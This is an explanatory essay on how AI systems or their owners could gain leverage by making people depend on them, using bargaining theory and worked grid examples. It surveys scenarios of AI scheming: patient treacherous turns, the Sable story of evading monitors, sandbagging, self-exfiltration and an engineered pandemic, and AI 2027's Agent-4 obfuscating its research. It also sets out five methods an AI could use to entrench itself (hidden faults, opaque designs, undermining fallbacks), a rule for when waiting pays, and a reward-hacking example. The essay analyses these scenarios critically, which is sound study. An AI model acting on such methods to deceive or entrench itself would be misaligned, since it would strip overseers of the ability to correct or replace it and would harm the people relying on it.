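# How AI Systems Could Gain Bargaining Power by Making People Depend on Them

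## What dependence, leverage and bargaining mean

An AI system could gain power over people without attacking anyone, if they came to rely on it so heavily that giving it up would do them serious harm. Its owner, or conceivably the system itself, could then set the terms on which it kept working and ask for a great deal in return. Most of the theory behind this worry predates modern AI and comes from economics, sociology and political science, where researchers studied why one firm, person or country can dictate terms to another. In the strongest version of the worry, an AI gives people solutions that work at first but later fail in ways that only the AI can repair.

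Suppose a city lets an AI system run its power grid. Outages become rare and bills go down. The engineers who used to balance the network retire, the city stops training new ones, and contractors rebuild the substations around the AI's control software. Ten years later, nobody can run the grid without the AI. If the supplier then asks for a higher price, or for a favour unrelated to electricity, the city will find it much harder to refuse than when it signed the contract, even though nothing has gone wrong and nobody has made a threat.

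The supplier could be the company that owns the AI, or it could be a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The bargaining calculation is the same in both cases, though almost everything else about them differs.

### Dependence and fallbacks

Dependence is the degree to which one party would be worse off if another stopped supplying something. People also say that one thing "depends" on another when it merely reacts to it, as the city's gas bill reacts to weather abroad. In *Interdependence and power* (1980), the political scientist David Baldwin argued that the older and more useful sense covers only relationships whose end would leave someone worse off. He also quoted the economist Albert Hirschman's point that what a country gains from trade is the same quantity as what it would lose if the trade stopped. So any good service creates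 some dependence, and the city depends on the AI from the first day by exactly as much as the AI improves on the old arrangement.

A party's fallback is what it is left with if cooperation stops. Over the ten years, the city's fallback changes from the old control room and its staff to a manual that no one has read and substations that no one else's software can operate. The pre-AI baseline, meaning how well off people were before they used the AI, stays the same, so the fallback can fall below it.

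Leaving the supplier also has an exit cost, which is the money, time and damage that leaving involves. The city would have to retrain a crew, rebuild equipment and sit through blackouts in the meantime. Economists call it lock-in when exit costs keep a user with a supplier it would otherwise leave. A city that is happy with its supplier is not locked in by this definition, but the supplier may already have leverage, the ability to get better terms by making it worse for the other side to refuse.

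### Emerson's rule

The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls as B finds other ways to get it. Power therefore belongs to a relationship rather than to one party. The grid supplier may have a great deal of power over this city and none over the next one, which kept its engineers.

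Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, so power exists before anyone uses it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) draws a related distinction for AI between power over others, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, and power to act, the ability to do a broad range of things oneself. Having power over people need not disempower them. A decent basketball coach, for example, has power over a willing team without disempowering it. In the city, the supplier has gained power over the council, which can no longer run a grid itself.

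Emerson also listed the ways the weaker side can restore the balance. The city could learn to want less of what the supplier offers, perhaps by accepting a simpler grid. It could find an alternative, such as a second supplier or a standby crew. It could give the supplier a reason to value something the city controls, or join with other cities so that the supplier has no other customers to turn to. He distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values until the stronger party's demands no longer bother it. For example, a council might come to see the supplier's requests as normal, but it would still depend on the supplier as much as before.

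There is some large-scale evidence that unequal dependence matters between countries. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, measured how unequally pairs of countries relied on each other's exports between 2001 and 2021, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. When the imbalance in a pair grew by one standard deviation, negotiation and other diplomatic engagement between the two rose by an average of 38.4% in the following year. The effect was stronger for hard-to-replace goods, as Emerson's rule would suggest. But Liu and Yang could not observe who came out ahead in the talks, so the finding supports the claim that dependence leads countries to negotiate more than the claim that the less dependent side wins. They also found that when relations with a partner sour, governments try to reduce their exposure, mainly by importing less from it.

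### The hold-up problem

Economists call what happens to the city in year ten a hold-up, in which a supplier demands better terms once the buyer has made investments that are useful only with that supplier. A buyer can also hold up a supplier. Brooks (2020), in *The holdup game*, credits the economist Victor Goldberg with bringing the term into modern use in 1976. Goldberg observed that a firm can choose among suppliers before it settles on a site, but afterwards the supplier it picked faces little competition.

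*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the standard analysis. In its example, a publisher rents an installed printing press for $5,500 a day, and the only other interested publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can push the rent down almost to $3,500, gaining nearly $2,000 a day, and the owner will still do better by accepting than by renting to the other publisher. The owner can also put pressure on the publisher, because a newspaper without a press loses money fast. He might claim that the machine has broken down, or that maintenance has become unusually expensive, and ask for more. Klein and colleagues remark that such behaviour is "difficult to prove and therefore litigate". Similarly, if a grid supplier reported that the control software needed an expensive overhaul,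 nobody left in the city could check.

Their example also shows that competition at the start does not guarantee competition later. Even if twenty firms bid for the grid contract, the winner would face no rivals once the city had rebuilt its substations. Sellers know this in advance. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe firms competing for this later power over buyers with low opening prices and introductory offers, so buyers get back early at least some of the extra they pay later.

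It is less clear how often hold-ups happen in practice. In the textbook case, Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies, is said to have exploited General Motors in the 1920s. Brooks recounts how researchers checked the claim that Fisher had refused to build its plants near those of General Motors and found it false. The economist Ronald Coase thought the two firms had had a normal business dispute. The logic of the hold-up still holds, but anyone using it to explain a particular dispute ought to check the facts first.

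### Nash's bargaining solution

Emerson's rule gives the direction of an effect but not its size. The usual starting point for working out the size is a theory by the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two rational parties with equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences and can both gain from a deal. It sets out conditions that a sensible settlement should meet: no other available deal should be better for both parties, removing deals they would not have chosen anyway should not change their choice, and they should do equally well if their positions are mirror images. Nash proved that only one settlement meets these conditions, whatever units are used for each side's satisfaction: the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, with each gain measured from that party's fallback. If the parties can pay each other in money,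 they split equally whatever the agreement adds.

Suppose the AI-run grid is worth 100 to the city, in millions of dollars a year, and the supplier has no running costs and earns nothing without the contract. In the first year the city could go back to its own engineers, which would be worth 80. Agreement adds 20 and each side gains 10, so the city pays 10 and keeps 90. The product of the gains is then 10 × 10 = 100, compared with 5 × 15 = 75 at a price of 5 or 15. More generally, the supplier gets half of the city's dependence, which is the difference between 100 and the value of the city's fallback.

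| Situation | City's fallback | Added by agreement | Supplier gets | City keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old engineers can take over | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Most of the skills have gone | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Stopping the AI causes damage | −50 | 150 | 75 | 25 |
| A rival can provide 95 | 95 | 5 | 2.5 | 97.5 |

The service is worth 100 in every row, but the supplier's income rises from 2.5 to 75 as the city's fallback gets worse. In the row with damage, the city signs willingly because keeping 25 is far better than −50, but 25 is also far less than the 80 it had before it bought the AI. The city drops below that baseline as soon as its fallback goes under 60, well before stopping the AI does any harm. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the philosopher Aydin Mohseni starts a formal model of bargaining between people and AI from the principle that bargaining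 guarantees each side only what it would have if bargaining failed.

In the same example, a standby crew that kept the fallback at 80 instead of 20 would save the city 30 a year in bargaining. The crew would therefore be worth paying up to 30 a year for, even if it never had to operate the equipment.

Nash's 1950 theory assumes that neither party can affect the other without the other's consent. That is reasonable if the −50 is just what happens when the software goes off, but not if the supplier would cause the damage deliberately. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to such threats. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that in this later version each side first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail, and those commitments determine the fallbacks. The commitments have to be real, because a supplier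 that would itself lose heavily by wrecking the grid may otherwise be bluffing.

The row with the rival also overstates the city's share. Binmore and colleagues show that an offer a party can take up only by walking away for good has no effect unless it beats what that party would get by staying. If it does, the party gets only the value of that offer. On their account, the city would keep 95 and the supplier would get 5. The supplier still loses most of its leverage, provided the 95 is what remains after the exit cost. A rival whose service is worth 100 but causes 50 worth of disruption to install gives the city a fallback of only 50.

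Patience also affects how the gain is split. In the model that Binmore and colleagues analyse, the two sides take turns making offers, and the side that minds delay less gets more. A city facing a blackout minds delay very much. If it minded delay three times as much as the supplier did, the supplier would take three quarters of the gain instead of half. The supplier gets less when it needs the deal too. If it had built a data centre for this one customer and would lose 30 without the contract, its take in the second row of the table would fall from 40 to 25.

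Real people may not bargain exactly this way. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), volunteers divided a sum of money while the experimenters varied what each would get if they failed to agree. The volunteers responded to those changes only about half as much as the theory predicts. If a city and its supplier behaved the same way, a drop in the city's fallback from 80 to 20 would raise the price by about 15 instead of 30. This is a good reason to distrust the exact numbers in the table, but not to think the effect disappears.

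### Engineered and unplanned dependence

This arithmetic is the same whatever made the fallback worse. The city's engineers may have left because nobody was responsible for keeping them, or because the supplier made sure they did. Unplanned dependence grows from many separate decisions, none of them made to gain the power it brings. Engineered dependence is what a supplier creates or deepens on purpose to gain that power.

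We can tell them apart by checking whether the supplier's fix works now, whether it creates a need later, whether only the supplier can meet that need (known as exclusive repair), and whether the supplier chose the fix because it would create such a need.

Suppose the AI rewrites the settings of the city's protective relays, the devices that cut off a faulty line, and outages stop. As the city grows, the settings go out of date and someone has to recalculate them, but the AI has left no method that an engineer or another AI system could follow. If the new settings had never worked, this would be bad workmanship, and the city would probably have cancelled the contract. If they had worked and never needed recalculating, it would be a good repair. If they needed recalculating but any competent firm could do it, the city would have an ordinary maintenance bill, limited by competition.

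It is harder to establish why the AI chose an undocumented method. It may have picked that method because it was the quickest way to stop the outages. If the supplier would have made the same choice even if a competitor stood to get all the later work, the dependence is unplanned, however much the supplier profits from it afterwards. Inspecting the relays cannot settle this, because their settings could be the same either way. An investigator would need evidence about which alternatives the supplier considered and why it rejected them.

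### Where the main views part

One view is that a patient misaligned AI would build dependence on purpose, because that is safer for it than open conflict. Another is that no one needs to plan anything. In Mohseni's summary, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that states and economies have served people partly because they needed human labour and thought, and that automation removes this need. A third view is that the leverage belongs to companies. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) apply Emerson's theory to AI services that remember everything their users tell them, which they think gives the firms an overwhelming advantage. More hopeful writers, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, expect people to keep their bargaining power as long as they remain indispensable.

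These views disagree about facts more than about theory. One disputed fact is whether AI systems will have goals beyond their assigned tasks. If they don't, people are bargaining only with the owner. Another is whether an AI can remain the only one able to make repairs when a city could ask a competing AI to look at the relays. The hopeful view depends on how long AI systems, or the firms behind them, will need something that only people can supply. All of the views depend on how much people's fallback has already weakened, and whether anyone would notice the decline while it was still easy to reverse.

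## The view that a patient AI would build dependence on purpose

A misaligned AI with a goal its developers would never allow would have good reason to hide it while they could still retrain the AI or switch it off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that revealing the goal early would defeat it, because people would do one or the other. Researchers call it a "treacherous turn" when such an AI stops cooperating. The classic example comes from *King Lear*, in which two daughters flatter their father until he gives them his kingdom, then take away his privileges and leave him out in a storm.

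The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that an AI behaving well while it waited to strike would also make itself indispensable. He proposed this in a paper, *Strategic Patience* (May 2025), and later in a magazine article, *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*. Because an AI does not age, a delay of decades might do little harm to its plans, though it would ruin a human conspirator's. In that time the AI could earn trust and work its way into power grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains, gaining leverage "with minimal immediate suspicion and little risk to itself". People would do most of the work of bringing it into these systems, because each step would make their lives easier. By the time the AI revealed its intentions, they would have lost most of their ability to resist.

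Such a plan would also protect the AI if it were caught. If a city council found its grid AI misbehaving in the first year, it would cancel the contract. Ten years later, the council would first have to consider whether the city could manage without the AI.

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast of the race to build advanced AI, has a similar scene. Researchers at the leading company find signs that their model, Agent-4, is working against them. For example, copies of it get better at some safety tasks when the researchers add random noise, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to fail. The safety team wants to shelve the model, but the company's whole project now relies on it and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Its successor, Agent-5, could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it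 prefers to become the trusted adviser of most senior officials. They come to feel that losing it would be like losing their laptop and their best friend at once.

Yampolskiy's argument describes what an AI would do if it were hostile, but leaves open how likely that is. He is pessimistic about that too. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that nobody could control a general superintelligence, an AI smarter than all people combined, and that only a permanent ban would be enough. If he is right that a hostile AI would be patient, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that an AI was safe. This also makes his view very hard to test, since a trustworthy AI would behave just as well.

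### Enmeshment

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) describes a similar outcome but explains it differently. In his story, which he calls hypothetical and far from certain, competition pushes companies to hand more and more decisions to AI agents. At first people check the agents' work carefully, but to save money they stop after months or years without a mistake. Some agents persuade their overseers that an off-switch is a needless liability. The savviest agents "enmesh themselves in essential functions like power grids, financial systems", or users' personal lives, which makes them hard to deactivate.

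In this account, selection largely explains how agents become entrenched, so no agent needs a plan that runs for decades. Companies remove the agents that are easy to remove and keep the rest, and after a while most agents in important positions are hard to dislodge. However, selection favours whatever has kept agents in place so far, which makes it a poor way to produce a trap that takes thirty years to work. Hendrycks also expects AI generations to pass extremely quickly, perhaps millions of them within a human lifetime, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of one undying AI waiting for decades.

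### The Sable story

The most detailed story of an AI making people depend on it is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SuperSummary's study guide to the book summarizes the full plot.

A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and runs it overnight on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems. Sable spends much of the night improving how it thinks, and its thoughts change so much that Galvanic's monitors no longer recognise the ones about escaping. Sable avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture still unproven when the book came out, because a proof would attract attention. It also shapes its reasoning so that the next round of training will strengthen the habits it wants to keep.

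Galvanic then sells Sable to other companies. The copies begin to work together, steal the file that contains Sable and run it in secret on 2,000 GPUs. Sable breaks into Galvanic and replaces a smaller public model, Sable-mini, with a version of its own design. Over the next few months it makes money, befriends lonely people and sabotages rival AI companies by corrupting their training runs. But it cannot reach some military laboratories, which might build a competitor. Sable wants to weaken people's control but still needs them to run power stations and factories for it, so it looks for a virus that would let it choose whom to save.

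Sable builds a specialist version of itself to design the virus, which escapes from an institute in San Francisco and spreads around the world. People have what seems like a mild cold, and about a month later they develop 12 types of cancer. Existing drugs treat only eight and are in short supply. Sable-mini can propose a cure for an individual patient after studying their genome for an hour, so the world devotes every GPU to running it, and researchers halve the time per patient within a week. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and nobody objects to automation any more because there are too few workers. The cancers return a year later, and robots replace the people who die. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable works out how to redesign its own mind, becomes a superintelligence and no longer needs anyone.

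Sable never makes a demand. Nash's theory assumes that the two sides know each other's preferences, but here people don't even know that there is another side. They hand over the world's computing power because it is their best hope of survival. Their fallback has become much worse, and Sable benefits just as it would if it had threatened them. But its leverage comes from an emergency it created, not from a solution that works at first and later fails. The plot comes closest to such a solution when the cancers return.

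Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They expect to be right about the ending, although they expect to be wrong about the path, just as a person can predict losing to a strong chess program without knowing its moves. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they mention another path, closer to Yampolskiy's, in which the economy gradually absorbs AI and people patch problems as they appear. Then, on an ordinary day, the AIs become able to cut humanity out if they coordinate.

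Many of the book's critics share its worry about advanced AI but disagree with it about how the danger would arrive. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), objects that the story relies on a sudden leap in ability that the book barely defends. Other researchers expect several competing AIs to improve over years, giving people many chances to catch them. A commenter makes similar points in *Why do I think the story involves a lot of discontinuity*, adding that in the story Galvanic does no serious testing before it releases Sable and no other AI does anything that matters. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on parables instead of evidence.

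A video version of the book's Sable scenario partly addresses the complaint about sudden leaps. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video leaves out the book's new technical breakthroughs and makes Sable more like a scaled-up version of current models, to show that these breakthroughs might not be necessary.

The lack of rivals matters more here. If another company's AI could also design the cures, Sable would lose most of its leverage, as the grid supplier did when the city had a good rival to turn to. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently see that rivals matter, since they have Sable spend months sabotaging them before it releases the virus. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they defend having only one AI as smart as Sable partly on grounds of realism.

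### Five ways to make people need an AI

An AI that wanted people to depend on it could try at least five methods. One is to leave a hidden fault in its work. For example, the software that runs the city's grid might contain an error that appears only when demand passes a certain level, several years later. The AI would need to predict roughly when that would happen, get the error past every reviewer, including other AIs, and remain the only one who could repair it once everyone was looking for it. Human saboteurs have planted faults in real equipment, but they did not usually need their victims to ask them for repairs. A fault is also risky for the AI because anyone who finds it can study it and ask how it got there.

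A design that nobody else understands can create dependence without containing any fault. This works only if people accept work they cannot check and other AIs cannot explain it to them. In *AI 2027*, when people ask Agent-4 to explain its research, it pretends the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing answers. An AI could easily deny doing this, since difficult work is often hard to explain. But the city could protect itself fairly cheaply by refusing to pay for any design until an outside engineer had operated it using only the manual.

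Some fixes increase the need for further fixes. Suppose the AI balances the grid so precisely that the city can put off building new power lines. Demand keeps growing without the new lines, so the next year the balancing is harder and the city needs the AI more. For this to work as a deliberate strategy, the AI would have to foresee it, and the council would have to keep choosing the cheap fix over the new lines. The AI might have nothing to hide, because the fix does what the city asked for. An AI rewarded for solving problems could also fall into this pattern without planning it.

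The AI could instead weaken the city's alternatives. It might advise the council to disband its standby crew or drop a second supplier. This would take influence over decisions outside its own job, but the AI may not need to lie. A standby crew sits idle almost every day, but having one strengthens the city's bargaining position. An AI that drew up the budget would only have to leave out that benefit.

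A manufactured emergency requires the most ability. The AI has to cause enormous harm without anyone tracing it back to the AI, and then stay ahead of the rest of the world in finding the remedy. But it doesn't need a long record of service, and it can push people far below their pre-AI baseline within months.

In the strongest version of the worry, the AI's solutions fail later in ways that only the AI can repair. This requires both a hidden fault and a design nobody else understands, because if others understood the design, the city would hire one of them to fix the fault. These methods also suit an AI that has plenty of time. In the best-known story of an AI deliberately making itself necessary, Sable is short of time because it fears that a competitor is on the way, and it releases its virus roughly half a year after Galvanic starts selling Sable.

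### When waiting pays

An AI would wait decades only if it cared about what happened that far in the future. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers whether training would produce that concern. Training can directly reward or punish a model only for results that arrive before training ends, so it never directly punishes a model for ignoring what happens later. The model could still acquire a longer-term goal by accident. For example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might learn to want as many coins as possible for all time, since that goal could earn the same reward. Similarly, evolution has been running for only a few billion years, but it produced some people who care about the next trillion.

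But Carlsmith also describes a game in which an agent can either take 1 point today or give 10 points to the agent that plays tomorrow. When researchers used a standard method to train simple agents on a game like this, the agents learned to take the 1 point, so training does not automatically produce patience. Developers might still train for it deliberately, perhaps by rewarding a model for decisions that look good for a company's long-term profits. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticises the book for hardly defending its assumption that a superintelligence must have long-term goals of its own. The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence with such goals could defeat us, but points out that many people expect something more like a much better ChatGPT.

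Even an AI with long-term goals might not gain by waiting. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models an AI that earns the same reward in every period until people shut it down. The AI can remove that risk by taking control, at a one-time loss of reward. Suppose it values each period's reward at 99% of the previous one's, and people have a 1% chance of shutting it down in each period. Cooperating forever is then worth about 50 periods' reward, and taking over is worth 99 minus the loss. The AI should take over if the loss is below about 49, and do so immediately, because nothing in the model improves with time and delay adds risk. So waiting makes sense only if something is growing, such as the AI's leverage. The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which removes one of the main reasons a real AI might have to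 wait.

An AI's leverage is how much it could expect to get if it acted now. The AI does better by waiting another year if (time preference) × (chance of not being replaced that year) × (growth factor of leverage) is greater than 1. An AI with a time preference of 0.99 values a gain next year at 99% of the same gain today. If its leverage grows by 10% a year and it has a 5% risk of being replaced, the result is 0.99 × 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.03, so it should wait. If the risk is 10%, the result is 0.98, so it should act now.

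| Yearly risk of replacement | Result if leverage grows 10% | Growth needed to make waiting pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.07 | 3.1% |
| 5% | 1.03 | 6.3% |
| 10% | 0.98 | 12.2% |
| 50% | 0.54 | 102% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 910% |

Yampolskiy's point that an AI does not age is relevant mainly to how much it minds delay, which makes little difference here. With a 10% risk of replacement, even an AI that did not mind delay would get only 0.99 from waiting, so it should still act. The choice depends on whether the AI can keep its position, and not aging does not ensure that, because a program can last forever on a disk without anyone using it.

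Leverage cannot keep growing at the same rate either. An AI that already has a 90% chance of getting everything it wants can improve its prospects by only about 11%, however long it waits. A weak AI has far more to gain from waiting, but people can also replace it more easily. People may also use the time to prepare. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that governments could improve internet security and require DNA laboratories to screen for dangerous orders, though they stress that extra time helps only if people use it.

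The rule treats acting as a single, all-or-nothing move. An AI that already got some of what it wanted each year just by being useful would give up less by waiting.

### Replacement and successors

Developers now replace their leading models within about a year. A typical model therefore falls near the bottom of the table, where its leverage would have to grow several-fold in a year to justify waiting. A model with no realistic chance of success today would not benefit from acting now either.

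A defender of this view could reply that dependence itself lowers the risk of replacement. The city might keep the same model for ten years because changing it would be expensive and frightening. This is a good reply, and it is why enmeshment would be worth the trouble. But newer AIs would keep arriving elsewhere, and after ten years one of them could probably read the old model's software and explain it to the council, so the old model would still be in use but would have lost much of its leverage.

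An AI could also escape replacement by stealing a copy of itself, as Sable does. But only the model running the grid has the leverage, so a copy hidden on a rented server would have none. Sable avoids this problem by putting its own design into the product everyone uses.

Otherwise the plan works only if later models share the goal. If developers replaced the model every year, the middle term in the rule would become the chance that each new model carried on the plan. With leverage growing at 10%, this chance would have to be about 92% every year. Even then, the goal would have only about a 43% chance of surviving ten replacements.

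Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes three ways an early misaligned AI might benefit from its successors and gives reasons to doubt each. Similar training might give the later AI similar goals, but not if each AI cares mainly about itself, and developers could deliberately vary the training. A later AI might reward the earlier one for its help, but the two cannot agree on this beforehand. The earlier AI could also try to shape the later one's goals during training, but it would have to do this secretly and with less feedback than its developers had when they tried and failed to shape its own goals.

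In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 uses 300,000 copies of itself, working at 60 times human speed, to build Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds this implausible and puts the chance that Agent-4 could do this well enough within a month at 7.4%, a figure he describes as intuition. He thinks Agent-4 would be more likely to hold back its replacement, for much the same reason that people worry about Agent-4. Redwood Research thinks a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it can carry out all AI research itself. It would then be choosing how to train its successor, and people would find it much harder to see what it was doing.

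An AI's goals may change from one task to the next. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses models that behave as if they had different goals in different contexts or at different times. Such a model could still make a simple deal with its developers, but its shifting goals would be a serious problem for a plan lasting decades.

### Whether such an AI would need to bargain

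An AI that can secretly rewrite its successor, ruin its rivals and make itself essential to every hospital and power station may be able to take what it wants without using leverage. In Yampolskiy's own scenario, the AI uses dependence to weaken resistance and then takes control directly instead of bargaining. Yudkowsky and Soares go further. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an especially slow scenario so that readers could follow it. Sable could plausibly have become a superintelligence almost immediately, in which case it would not have needed the virus, the cures or anyone's GPUs.

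This objection is right about an AI of that strength. It applies less to one that is very good at persuasion and engineering but still needs people to run power stations and make chips. Even Sable spends years in that position. Such an AI might lose an open fight yet be too useful to switch off, in which case it would gain a great deal from people's dependence on it.

The length of this stage is uncertain. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that if progress is very fast, AIs may go quickly from being so weak that people can control them without offering anything to being so strong that no credible offer would satisfy them. Slower progress would leave more time for leverage to matter.

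An AI in this middle position would also have a reason to side with people. Like them, it cannot be confident that later AIs will share its goals. Redwood Research therefore proposes offering such an AI a deal, in which a foundation would hold money to spend on the AI's interests if it revealed its misalignment and helped make later models safe. An AI that expected its developers to replace it within a year might prefer this deal to a plan that would take thirty years to work.

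## The view that dependence grows without anyone planning it

A city could lose the ability to run its grid without AI through ordinary budget decisions, even if no AI wanted that to happen. The best-known version of this argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI tried to seize power.

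### Institutions that stop needing people

Institutions serve people partly because people steer them openly, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason may matter more: institutions have never been able to function without people's work. A government that needs skilled workers and a willing army has a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders. By contrast, states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes can give their citizens less attention.

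In Emerson's terms, people have power over institutions because institutions depend on them. AI could weaken that power, since people would come to need AI more while employers and governments came to need people less. For example, when the city's engineers ran the grid, they could win a pay rise by threatening to walk out, but once an AI runs it, a strike does the city almost no harm.

Competition makes dependence on AI hard to resist. A company that insists on checking every AI decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human soldiers and officials may fear falling behind its rivals. Employers also have to pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few similar obligations for AI. And people have less reason to train for a job they expect AI to take, so the supply of skilled workers can shrink before AI is ready to replace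 them.

Some remedies only shift people's dependence elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, people would be fed, but they would depend on the state, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would give the state economic leverage over its citizens.

In their milder scenario, people stay rich or get richer but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In their severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. They think this could plausibly end in human extinction. The oil states are some evidence for the early steps of this argument. The last step is much more speculative because it requires AI to replace people in nearly every role, including roles that voters might want to reserve for people by law.

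### A pace that only AI can match

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes how reliance on AI could reinforce itself. AI first writes emails and does administrative work, then runs projects, and later whole departments and supply chains. As these operations speed up, everyone who deals with them needs AI to keep pace, until switching it off would risk economic collapse.

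This is a problem even for cities that prepare well. Suppose our city keeps its standby crew fully trained, while AI systems start adjusting every few seconds how much power factories, batteries and car chargers draw. The crew could still run the grid of ten years ago, but it can't keep up with today's. The city's fallback has become worse even though the crew has lost no skills and the supplier has done nothing.

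Competition can even leave companies earning less than they did before AI. Suppose two freight companies each earn $10 million a year. An AI scheduler saves a company $2 million a year, and if only one company has it, that company also takes $4 million of the other's profit. The first to adopt it earns $16 million and its rival earns $6 million. The rival then adopts it too, and both earn $12 million before paying for the AI, so if it costs each of them more than $2 million a year, both earn less than they did without it.

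Either company could go back to scheduling by hand, but it would earn only 6 if it did so alone. If a single supplier sells the AI and bargains with each company separately, Nash's solution evenly splits the 6 that each agreement adds. Each company pays 3 and keeps 9, which is less than the 10 it earned before AI. If the companies bargained together, their fallback would be 10 each, so each would pay 1 and keep 11. They would also do well if several suppliers competed for their business. So competition among users can give a supplier leverage it never planned to have, but how much depends on whether the users can act together and whether the supplier has rivals.

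### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, for example, AI creates a problem that people then want AI to handle. The field drew a lot of attention in 2026 after the AI company Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

In the past, only highly skilled people or governments could carry out an attack like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to let novices find weaknesses in software automatically and attack many targets at once. Power grids and water systems are especially exposed, because their operators often can't stop them to install fixes, and some run software whose maker has gone out of business. An attacker could make digital thermostats turn on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

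AI could also help the defenders. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes how even a small city hall could have AI security staff installing updates and watching for suspicious activity around the clock. Cheap AI programming would also let developers fix more bugs without giving up new features. The essay predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers overall, although attackers may adopt it sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to keep the advantage against critical infrastructure, where they need to find only one weakness that defenders missed.

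This disagreement is about whether the city would end up safer than it was before AI. Either way, the city would want AI for its defence, because attackers would still have theirs if the city switched its own off.

No one seems to have intended this dependence. Attackers want to make money or cause damage, and defenders want protection. AI companies want models that are good at programming, and a model that can find bugs to fix can also find bugs to exploit. A company that sells both powerful models and security tools benefits when people fear attacks. But it would probably want its models to be good at programming even if a competitor sold all the security tools, so the dependence is unplanned by the test given earlier.

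The city could also protect its relays without AI, by disconnecting them from the internet, keeping manual controls or using simpler software. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* gives the example of TeX, a typesetting program that has almost no bugs because its creator, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since. If several companies sell AI security, none of them has much leverage over the city. But if many organisations came to rely on one shared AI system for protection, its owner would gain a great deal of leverage. The essay describes a shared system as a possible advantage, because defenders could concentrate on securing and updating it.

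### A cleaner that makes its own mess

An AI might also learn to create problems without planning to gain power from them, because its training happened to reward it for doing so. Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. The robot gets 1 point for each unit of dirt it collects. If the floor has 5 units of dirt on it, collecting them once earns 5 points. If the robot then tips the dirt out and collects it again, its total rises to 10, and it can keep adding points this way indefinitely.

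The robot doesn't need to understand any of this. It might spill some dirt by accident, earn points for cleaning it up and spill dirt more often afterwards. If a second robot always got to the spilled dirt first, an AI with a deliberate strategy would stop spilling because it no longer earned points, while a robot with a trained habit might carry on until further training removed the habit.

Developers often add extra rewards to guide a program towards a goal, which is called reward shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to do this without changing which behaviour is best. The developer gives every state of the world a score, called its potential, and bases the extra reward on how much the score changes. For the cleaner, the score could be minus the amount of dirt on the floor.

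| What the robot does | Dirt left on the floor | Points for dirt collected | Points for change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects the dirt | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tips it out | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Collects it again | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 10 | 5 |

When the robot's points come from changes in the score, it loses as many by dumping out dirt as it gains by collecting it again.

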